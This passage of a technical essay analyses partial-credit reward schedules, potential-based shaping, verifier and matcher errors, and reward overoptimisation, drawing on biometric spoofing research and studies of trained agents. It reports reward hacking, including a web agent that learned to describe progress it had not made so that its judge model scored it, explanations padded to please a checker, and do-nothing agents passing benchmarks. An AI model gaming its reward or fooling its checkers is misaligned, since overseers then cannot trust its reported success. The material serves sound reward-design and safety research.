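The judge assessed 25 attempts correctly under the plain rule and 26 under the stricter one. With the stricter rule, it accepted six fewer failures but rejected five more successes. That is a good trade for *VLAW*, because it can replace a rejected success by simulating another attempt, whereas the policy learns to imitate any failure the judge accepts. The trade would be worse for a robot that seldom succeeds and has to make every attempt in the real world.

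Forty attempts are few. Two acceptances out of 18 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

The share of failures among accepted attempts also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Before this training, the robot drew a complete circle in 22% of its attempts. If simulated attempts also succeeded 22% of the time and the judge's error rates were the same for this task, 46% of the accepted drawings would be failures even with the stricter threshold.

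After two rounds of training, the robot drew the circle 78% of the time, and its average success rate over five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. *VLAW*'s ablations vary the training data, not the threshold, so they don't show how much the stricter rule contributed. At a 78% success rate, failures would make up only 6% of the accepted drawings if the remaining failures are no more convincing to the judge than the earlier ones.

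## Deciding when partial credit is paid

A robot that gets no reward until the whole table is right may never learn to lay it. If an untrained robot gets each of the five relations right in one attempt out of ten, independently of the others, it lays the whole table about once in 100,000 attempts. But it gets at least one relation right in 41% of attempts, so partial credit gives it something to learn from almost at once. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog just for going into the closet and asks for more later.

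A designer who wants partial credit still has to decide when to pay it. There are four common schedules:

- Every step pays the current score.
- A step pays only if the score rises, and it pays the amount of the rise.
- Every step pays the change in the score, which can be negative.
- Only the last step pays, and it pays the final score.

Under edit distance with unit costs, START scores 0.71, and each added relation raises the score by less than the one before, from 0.072 for the first to 0.048 for the last. The table below gives the total reward for an episode of 20 moves, where each move can add or remove one relation. In the first two columns, the agent waits once it has finished.

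| Schedule | Lay the whole table | Leave the cup empty | Place and remove the plate ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score at every step | 19.47 | 18.71 | 14.84 |
| Increases only | 0.294 | 0.246 | 0.719 |
| Signed changes | 0.294 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Final score only | 1 | 0.952 | 0.706 |

### Stalling before the last step

Laying the whole table always earns more than leaving the cup empty, but these totals assume that pouring never fails. Suppose instead that a failed pour returns the table to START for the rest of the episode. If every step pays the current score, a successful pour adds 0.048 to each remaining step and a failed one takes away 0.246. With a chance $f$ of failure, pouring is worthwhile when

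$$(1-f)\times 0.048 > f\times 0.246, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad f < \frac{0.048}{0.048+0.246} \approx 0.16 .$$

An agent that fails more than about 16% of the time therefore earns more by leaving the cup empty. The number of remaining steps doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Paying for signed changes or paying once at the end gives the same threshold, since the agent still weighs a gain of 0.048 against a loss of 0.246.

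Rewarding the agent at every step also gives it a reason to stall, even if it never spills. If the episode ends as soon as the table is complete, an agent that finishes on the fifth move collects 4.47, while one that leaves the cup empty until the twentieth move collects 18.71. Using the score minus 1 as the reward reverses this incentive, because every step with an unfinished table then lowers the total.

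Giving partial credit at every step can also discourage useful detours. Suppose the robot has to carry the cup to a tap and back, which takes ten steps. While "cup behind plate" is missing, the robot loses 0.052 per step, or 0.52 in total. Once the full cup is back, it gains 0.048 per step, so the trip is worthwhile only if more than 11 steps remain afterwards. If credit is given for signed changes or only at the end, the robot loses nothing by the detour as long as it gets back in time.

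### Cycling for repeated credit

If only increases in resemblance are rewarded, a spill isn't penalized, so the agent always has a reason to pour. But it can also take the fork off a finished table and put it back, earning about 0.05 per cycle indefinitely. A penalty of 0.01 per move wouldn't prevent this, since the two moves in a cycle would lose only 0.02.

Cycling earns the most reward on a bare table, because the first relation adds the most. Placing the plate five times earns more than laying the whole table once. If the robot can lay the table again after a spill, it earns more by spilling than by pouring well, because restoring the four lost relations earns 0.246 and a successful pour earns 0.048.

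In the classic case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and gives a smaller version. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If a backward move also loses 3 points, the pair earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

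*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

One remedy is to reward the agent only when the score exceeds its highest value so far in the episode. This stops the cycling, but the agent keeps its credit for a table that it later knocks over. One-time rewards for reaching a threshold, such as the one Huang and colleagues used with embeddings, have the same drawback.

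### Potential-based shaping

Signed changes stop the cycling without this drawback. If the scores during an episode are $\Phi_0, \Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_T$, the total reward is

$$(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+(\Phi_T-\Phi_{T-1}) = \Phi_T-\Phi_0 .$$

If a designer rewards each signed change in score, the intermediate scores cancel and the total reward is the final score minus the initial one. The agent finds out sooner which moves helped than it would with a single reward at the end, which may speed up learning. But near misses still earn credit, so the agent can exploit the same false matches. EMPTY CUP, for example, still earns 0.246 out of a possible 0.294, or 84%.

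Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add such changes to an existing reward $R$ without altering the best policy. The added term has to have the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The similarity score can serve as $\Phi$. With later rewards discounted, the sum telescopes again:

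$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, this equals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence, so only $R$ distinguishes one policy from another. Klassen states the proof in terms of $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also show that additions of any other form can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

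The guarantee is useful only if $R$ expresses the true goal, for example by giving 1 for a table that meets every required condition. Shaping then helps the agent reach that goal. If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so the agent has no goal to pursue. If $R$ gives full reward for a cracked plate, so does the shaped reward.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential of every terminal state has to be zero when episodes have a finite length. In effect, the last step takes back all the partial credit. Here is how much that matters for pouring, if a failed pour again returns the table to START and later rewards aren't discounted:

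| Reward | Pouring is worthwhile if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| Signed changes only | 84% of the time |
| 1 for a correct table, plus signed changes | 19% |
| 1 for a correct table, plus signed changes at a tenth of the weight | 2.4% |
| 1 for a correct table, plus shaping with a final potential of zero | 0% |

Adding a reward for an exact match produces most of the improvement. Giving partial credit a small weight produces most of the rest, which is useful if the designer isn't sure that the code handles the final step correctly. Partial credit also has to be zero when time runs out, or an agent can wait at a near miss until the end.

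Leaving $\gamma$ out of the formula also breaks the guarantee if the training algorithm discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot gets four relations right and wrecks the table 100 steps later. With a discount of 1% per step, the loss counts 37% as much as the gain, so the robot keeps 0.156 of the 0.246 it gained. With $\gamma$ in the formula, the robot loses 0.0095 for each step it holds the table at 0.952, and these losses exactly offset the 0.156.

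Even correct shaping doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a proof that shaping is equivalent to starting with $\Phi$ as the value estimates, for agents that store a separate value for every state. A poor first guess can therefore slow learning. In a grid world, *RECREG* (2026) found that one potential-based scheme slightly destabilised learning and led to a suboptimal policy, while another made learning more stable and reached the optimum. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a humanoid robot learning to run. Shaping sped up learning only marginally, though the results depended less on how strongly the designer weighted it.

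Klassen suggests using a potential close to the total reward that the best policy can expect from each state. Similarity to the target can be far from that total. If a robot spills half the time and can't recover, EMPTY CUP is worth 0.5 under an exact reward, but its similarity to the target is 0.952.

### Rewarding a more complete scene graph

Three systems from 2026 reward changes in a score, though they measure progress in different ways. The closest to the laid table is a simulated agent that explores a room and adds the objects it sees to a scene graph. In *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation*, Küble, Hüller and colleagues (2026) reward it for the signed change in a score based mainly on the recall of objects and relations. Objects stay in the graph once the agent has seen them, so the formula's omission of the discount does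 little harm, and the agent can't earn credit by losing an object and finding it again. Turning on the spot doesn't help, since repeated views of an object from one position don't count.

Küble and colleagues also add fixed bonuses, and these don't telescope. The agent gets 0.005 for a successful move and loses 0.02 for a collision, and every step costs 0.001. If a share $p$ of its moves avoids collisions, walking back and forth is profitable in itself when

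$$0.005\,p-0.02\,(1-p)-0.001>0,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 84%. A further bonus of 0.05 for stopping once nothing new has turned up for five steps doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent can walk first and stop later. In rooms held out from training, none of the trained agents avoided collisions in more than 77% of its moves, so walking for its own sake didn't pay. A better navigator would have a reason to keep going.

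The share of objects the agent found rose from 48% to 58% with a newer learning algorithm, and to 93% when the agent also had a larger set of moves. All versions used the same reward function, so these gains aren't evidence about when to give partial credit. The weakest agent mostly turned on the spot and travelled only about 0.1 m per episode, yet it collected a total reward of 0.69, compared with 1.11 for the best agent. Exploring earned more reward, so this was a failure of learning and not an exploit. But someone who looked only at the reward might have thought the agent was doing fairly well.

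### Paying for each line of a drawing

Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, varied when rewards are given. They trained a model to reproduce images as SVG code. After every drawing command, a program renders the unfinished picture and compares it with the target. The change in similarity becomes a reward for the code tokens leading up to that point. The model also gets a reward for the final picture, relative to its other attempts at the same image.

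The results below are for illustrations, with pixel error as the measure of quality.

| Training | Pixel error (lower is better) | Average length of the code, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 11,300 |
| Final similarity only | 5.08 | 5,700 |
| Changes only | 2.27 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 2,500 |

Final similarity alone barely changed the pixel error, though it improved other measures of quality. People preferred the version trained on both rewards to the one trained on final similarity alone 74% of the time. The extra rendering took up about half of the training time, but the combined reward also did better when both versions trained for equally long.

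For scientific diagrams written in another language, TikZ, rewarding the changes alone scored 81.1 on a measure of visual similarity partway through training, barely above the 80.9 from rewarding the final similarity. Combining the two scored 83.8.

The shorter code is evidence against cycling, since repeatedly drawing shapes and covering them up would have taken more code. The model also has little to gain from cycling. If each token received full credit for all later changes, its total credit would be the final similarity minus the similarity so far. Adding the final reward would count the final similarity twice, which doesn't change which drawing is best. This is true even though the final potential isn't zero, because that potential is itself the reward.

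The best results came from giving up this guarantee. For SVG, a change counted 10% less for each token of distance, so a change ten tokens later had 35% of its full weight. Kaduri and colleagues describe this as accepting some bias to get a less noisy learning signal. The reward measures only resemblance, whatever the weighting.

### Potentials from observed successes

*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases the potential on successful attempts instead of resemblance. A language model makes eight attempts at a task, such as cleaning a kettle and putting it on a shelf in a simulated house described in text. The program combines the attempts into one graph whose nodes are whole states, so attempts that pass through the same state share a node. A state $d$ actions from the nearest observed success gets a potential of $0.9^d$, and a state with no observed path to success gets 0. Each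 action earns the change in potential, so an action that leads closer to success can earn credit even if the attempt later fails.

Under this scheme, EMPTY CUP would have a potential of 0.9 if some attempt had filled the cup from that state in one action. If the jug were empty and no attempt had recovered from that, the potential would be 0, however closely the table resembled the target. The potential doesn't account for risk, so EMPTY CUP would still get 0.9 if only one pour in eight had succeeded.

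A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 75.5% of household tasks when trained on both the potentials and the final outcome, and on 59.4% when trained on the outcome alone. Training on the potentials alone lowered its success rate from 13.5% to 7.0%. This isn't a clean test of signed changes as the whole reward, because Feng and colleagues transform the changes before training on them. They compare each action only with others taken from the same state and rescale the differences, and an action with nothing to compare it with counts for zero. The sum therefore no longer telescopes, and a policy can do well on these comparisons without finishing the task.

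The gain over earlier methods is also smaller than it appears in the main comparison, where GiGPO, the strongest competing method at this model size, reached 64.6%. With longer training and the same clean-up of states and invalid actions, GiGPO reached 78.6%, compared with 82.8% for the potentials. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Still, tying credit to real successes avoids a problem that Feng and colleagues saw with a fixed judge. They rewarded a shopping agent with scores from Web-Shepherd, a model that rates each action of a web agent. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.91 while the success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. They gave Web-Shepherd the agent's earlier thoughts and actions but not the pages the agent had visited, and the agent learned to describe progress it hadn't made. A judge given the pages too might have been harder to fool.

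If all eight attempts fail, potentials based on successes are all 0 and no action earns credit. Similarity to a target still provides a signal at that stage, so a designer could use it as the potential early on and switch to observed successes once there are some. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, so the switch needn't alter the best policy, provided an exact reward for the true goal is in place throughout.

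## How much gaming to expect from a matcher's error rate

Suppose a pass-or-fail matcher accepts 1 in 10,000 badly laid tables. That sounds safe, but the figure describes tables that nobody chose in order to fool the matcher. Training tries a great many tables and repeats whatever earns reward. If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false match, the chance of at least one in 10,000 tries is

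$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

Designers of fingerprint and face matchers have faced this problem for decades. They report a false-accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. They measure it on "zero-effort impostors", who present their own face or finger without trying to pass for anyone else. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, describe these impostors as the weakest kind of attacker. Other researchers have measured what happens when someone deliberately searches for a matcher's errors, which is closer to what training does.

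### Climbing towards acceptance

An attacker who can see a matcher's similarity score can make small random changes to an input and keep those that raise the score, much as a policy learns from a graded reward. Soutar and colleagues described this attack in 1999. An industry group, the BioAPI Consortium, then recommended that matchers round their scores, so that most small changes would not visibly change the score.

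*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) tested this defence on a commercial face matcher. Each run made 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours on a PC of the time. Adler converted the scores into the probability that two pictures show the same person. In a typical run, this probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, 0.997 with moderate rounding and 0.978 with coarse rounding. The search still worked because added noise kept the score close to a rounding boundary, where a small change to the picture could change the rounded score. Coarse rounding helped somewhat, since a system with a false-accept rate of 1% would have rejected the final picture.

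Climbing isn't always faster than guessing. In *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006) attacked 150 accounts on each of two fingerprint matchers. One, NFIS2, links compatible pairs of fingerprint features into graphs and scores larger graphs higher. The other runs on a smart card. The table compares the best version of the climbing attack with what the same number of independent guesses, using other people's real fingerprints, would achieve.

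| Matcher | False-accept rate | Tries | Accounts broken by climbing | Accounts expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFIS2 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 40 | 95 |
| Smart card | 0.16% | 640 | 123 | 96 |

On NFIS2, climbing was slower than guessing, although it broke into as many as 145 accounts when allowed 5,000 tries. But climbing needed no real fingerprints, whereas guessing needs more than a thousand.

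Hiding the score doesn't prevent search either. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) attacked face matchers that answer only yes or no. If the false-accept rate is 1 in 10,000, finding a first accepted input takes 10,000 tries on average. The attack then recovered the stored embedding almost exactly, and the number of further tries was roughly proportional to the embedding's length. Faces rebuilt from these embeddings passed more than 98% of the time. However, the attack assumes that the attacker can submit any list of numbers to the matcher without going through a camera.

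### Inputs that match many people

Some inputs match far more people than the false-accept rate would suggest. In 2017, Aditi Roy, Nasir Memon and Arun Ross studied the partial fingerprints that small phone sensors record. They defined a MasterPrint as a print that matches at least 4% of the others in a sample. According to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, they found an average of 92 MasterPrints in every 800 partial prints, but only one in 800 full prints. With artificial MasterPrints, they matched 26% to 65% of users within five tries, depending on how many partial prints the system stored for each user.

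*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) searched for such prints with a neural network that generates realistic fingerprint images. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network's inputs to produce an image that matched as many people as possible. Each person had 12 stored partial prints, and matching any one of them counted as matching that person. The table therefore also shows how often an ordinary print would match a person, assuming 12 independent comparisons.

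| False-accept rate per comparison | Ordinary print | Optimised print, people used in the search | Optimised print, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 89.4% | 76.7% |

At the middle setting, the optimised print matched new people about 19 times as often as an ordinary one. At the strictest setting, most of the gain disappeared with new people, and the 1.1% is only four people. Results were mixed on two matchers that the search had not used. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, a print in the style of phone-sensor images, like those in the table, matched only 2.8% of people on one matcher and 3.6% on the other. A print in the style of inked fingerprints matched 23.1% on the older matcher but only 0.8% on the newer one.

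Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed a measure for this risk. A "wolf" is an input that matches several people's stored templates. If $s$ is an input and $t$ a template, the false-accept rate (FAR) and the wolf attack probability (WAP) are

$$\text{FAR}=\underset{s\,\in\,\text{people}}{\text{average}}\;\underset{t}{\text{average}}\;P(s \text{ matches } t),\qquad \text{WAP}=\max_{s\,\in\,\text{all inputs}}\;\underset{t}{\text{average}}\;P(s \text{ matches } t).$$

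The false-accept rate is an average over human samples, while the wolf attack probability is the rate for the single worst input, which may be one that no human finger could produce.

A matcher's error rate on random inputs can be far lower than the rate at which an agent can fool it. Une and colleagues analysed a fingerprint matcher that accepts an input if at least 25 of its feature points agree with the 40 in the template. A random input with 40 points passes with probability $2^{-111}$. Filling all 400 possible positions, a form of overfilling, raises the probability to $2^{-21}$, or about one in two million.

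Une and colleagues also found an input that matches everybody in a finger-vein matcher. The matcher labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted a mismatch only where one picture had vein and the other had background, so a picture made up entirely of ambiguous pixels never mismatched. They found no such input for the complete finger-vein system, which first has to extract the labels from an infrared image. The scene-graph editor that Chen and colleagues trained had a weakness similar to the matcher's, since an object with no stated colour matched any colour.

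Modern matchers are harder to fool. Paik and colleagues report that earlier "master faces" did no better than ordinary impostors against recent face-recognition systems. Their own attack did better by tailoring the faces to the target system's underlying software, which anyone can pay to use. At a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000, it succeeded within 5 to 30 tries 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as that rate predicts. Even at 9.5 times the predicted rate, an attacker with 30 tries would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But training usually allows far more tries than a phone or a bank does.

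### Four predictions about rewards

These experiments suggest four predictions about training an agent on a matcher's score:

- The matcher's ordinary error rate understates how often it will be wrong during training.
- A graded score makes false matches easier to find.
- Some generic outputs score well against many targets.
- Rounding the score slows the search for false matches but doesn't stop it.

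The prediction about error rates has the most support from trained agents. For example, the shopping agent's average score from Web-Shepherd rose while its success rate fell. When successes are rare, even an accurate matcher can give most of its rewards to failures. The untrained robot described earlier lays the table correctly about once in 100,000 attempts. If the matcher accepts 1 in 10,000 wrong tables, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong tables, even though the matcher judges 99.99% of tables correctly.

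Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when false matches take over. They assume a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct output, and an idealised form of training that always moves in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Let $q$ be the share of false matches among accepted outputs. Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which changing the policy's parameters makes false matches, correct outputs and rejected outputs more likely. Then $q$ grows exactly when

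$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of output, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$. The share of false matches then grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. With ten false matches for every correct table, it grows. Correct tables also become more common at first, so an early check of true success would look encouraging. They become rarer only once the robot passes about half the time.

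In a real network, learning one behaviour also affects others, so the tipping point needn't be one half. If learning to lay tables correctly also makes false matches more likely, they can take over even if they start at less than half. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the record of outputs and verdicts alone, since it looks the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong, so somebody has to inspect the accepted outputs themselves.

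### Measuring the error before and after training

In the most direct experiment, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, November 2026) trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. Each explanation cites some of ten features, such as the user's role. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score. They then trained the model with flawed checkers and tracked the true score.

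Each checker's selection error, measured before training, is how often it picks the worse of two explanations. All runs started from a model with a true score of 0.731.

| What the checker rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score (average of two runs) | 0 | 0.871 |
| The true score, but with some similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
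| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when the checker had no penalty for extra features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. With the checker that rewarded only recall, the average difference between reward and true score was 0.090 on a set of test explanations before training. After training it had roughly tripled to 0.282, even though the test set had included padded explanations. With the checker that rewarded citing enough features, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.273.

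The error rate alone didn't predict the damage. The checker that looked only at the decision had by far the highest selection error, yet it did less harm than the two that encouraged padding. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Whether the policy can produce an error on purpose matters more than the matcher's error rate. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school maths problems in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in *Montezuma's Revenge*, probably because their false positives were at fixed places on the map that an agent could learn to reach, whereas a policy can't learn to produce random errors.

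The type of failure was also easier to predict than its size. In ten replication runs with other models and settings, training on the "enough features" checker always gave a lower true score than training on the exact checker, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. But the size of the loss varied, so a designer can't convert a selection error of 0.2 into an expected loss.

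### Graded scores, generic outputs and rounding

Suppose a table has ten elements, each right or wrong, and the agent can switch any of them. If the score is the number of right elements, the agent can switch one at a time and keep each change that raises the score, so it needs about ten trials. If the agent learns only whether the whole table passes, it may need to try all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations.

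This prediction still rests mostly on analogy. Arunkumar and colleagues' pass-or-fail check did less harm than two of their graded checks, but the checks also measured different things. Earlier comparisons of strict and graded rewards, such as those for R1-SGG, measured how well models learned the task, not how quickly they found false matches. A graded score also leads an agent to the right table faster, so the slower learning from removing it may outweigh any reduction in gaming.

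Trained models have produced generic outputs, at least when they write text. Padding works for almost any access-control decision, and the invented objects in *SpatialThinker* and the long lists in *VLM-R1* followed the same pattern. With six objects and five types of relation, a model can write 150 relations between pairs of objects. A graph that lists them all has a recall of 1 against every target built from those objects. One habit can therefore earn a perfect score on many tasks, which makes it easier to learn than the right answer to each. A robot can't combine every arrangement in this way, because a fork can't be on both sides of a plate at once, and there is little evidence on whether physical agents find comparable arrangements.

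The evidence on rounding comes from biometrics, not from trained agents, but there is reason to expect the same result with agents. A policy usually acts partly at random, so a small improvement that leaves the rounded score unchanged on one attempt can still make a higher rounded score more likely on the next. The average reward over many attempts therefore still rises, and the policy's randomness serves the same purpose as the noise that Adler added.

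Rounding can also create false matches. Rounding to the nearest tenth raises the edit-distance score of EMPTY CUP from 0.952 to 1, so the robot gains nothing by pouring the water. Rounding down lowers the score to 0.9 and roughly doubles the reward for pouring, from 0.048 to 0.1.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A false match does not always become an exploit, because an agent can also score well by reaching the target state. An impostor can pass as someone else only through a false match, whereas a robot rewarded for laying a table can lay it properly. Raising the match score step by step may lead an attacker to a false match but take the robot past it to a properly laid table.

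An agent can also reach only some of the states that a matcher accepts. The inputs that fooled the fingerprint and finger-vein matchers most badly could not have come from a real finger. A robot can exploit a false match only if the state is physically possible and the robot can get to it through other states. A model that writes its own graph faces almost no such limit.

The 63% figure assumes independent tries, but tries in training aren't independent, so the figure can be too high or too low. A policy that has never moved the second cup won't discover TWO CUPS, however many episodes it runs. But once a policy has found a false match it can repeat, it may produce that match in most later episodes. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but an exploit has to work reliably, so the robot can't exploit a false match caused by a momentary camera glitch. Designers can learn more by searching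 for errors that a policy could reproduce than by measuring the error rate on a larger random sample.

### Can an approximate reward be impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether an imperfect reward could be safe however hard an agent optimises it. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of available policies that includes an open set. The last assumption roughly means that, for at least one policy, every small change to its action probabilities is allowed. Under these assumptions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total reward.

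The reason is that expected reward is linear:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If every small change is allowed, the policy can shift these visit counts in every direction that the environment permits. Two linear functions that slope in different directions always have some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

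In the laid-table example, let the true reward be 1 for a correct table and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy be edit-distance similarity.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always ends in START | 0.71 | 0 |
| Always ends in EMPTY CUP | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always lays the table correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Lays it correctly half the time, otherwise ends in START | 0.85 | 0.5 |

With only the first three policies, the proxy never scores a worse policy above a better one. Adding the fourth creates a reversal, because the proxy gives a higher score to always leaving the cup empty than to laying the table correctly half the time.

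Some restrictions on the set of policies can therefore help. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, isn't enough, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, they prove that every reward has some proxy that ranks policies differently without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

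The result for finite sets guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer's matcher may not be one. Fully deterministic policies form a finite set in these environments, yet making the robot deterministic wouldn't remove the reversal shown in the table. If pouring fails half the time and returns the table to START, a robot that always pours gets the same rewards as the fourth policy.

The theorem is relevant to neural networks because they usually assign probabilities to actions, and training adjusts those probabilities gradually. But a given network may be unable to make every small change independently. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set allow safe proxies, while others don't.

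The theorem also gives no estimate of how likely training is to find a reversal, or how much harm that reversal would do. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that training would never encounter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which the proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition is too forgiving for someone who wants the table laid. A robot that never filled the cup and then learned to stop at EMPTY CUP would not count as hacking, because its true reward was zero throughout.

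### How far to optimise

A designer can still limit how hard an agent optimises a reward that can be gamed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimisation. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges to label the training data for proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

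They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if its probabilities haven't changed and grows as they do. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward gained through reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The gain rises, peaks at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$, and then falls. It is back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

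Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same, and gold reward peaked at a similar divergence. Penalising divergence during training didn't measurably raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so it had no measurable advantage over stopping earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the same formula fits it.

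Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

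Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks overoptimising the proxy. More data raises it only slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the data-limited part by 38%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

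These curves come from chat models and learned judges of preference, so the numbers don't carry over to a graph matcher. A hand-written matcher has no $M$. If it doesn't check for cracks, more data won't add that check, and its designer can't know in advance where true success will peak. The curves are useful as a reason to measure true success throughout training, because the score can keep rising long after the tables have started to get worse.

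## Testing the matcher before and during training

A designer can find many false matches before training by scoring states already known to be wrong. The easiest one to try is the agent's starting state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A program compares the database at the end of each conversation with a stored goal state, much as a matcher compares a perceived graph with a target graph.

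Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that output the whole database passed slightly more, 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks also require certain text in the reply. Repeating each task doesn't expose the problem, since an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time.

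The successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the graders of 146 of its airline and banking tasks with deliberately spoiled solutions. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and in 23 of these an agent that did nothing got full marks. In another 33 tasks, the grader rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with one step left out. These graders caught, on average, only 53% of a task's near misses. The graders of the other 89 tasks passed every test.

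These are graders for software agents. Published audits of matchers for physical scenes are scarce, but the same tests apply to them.

### A fixed set of wrong states

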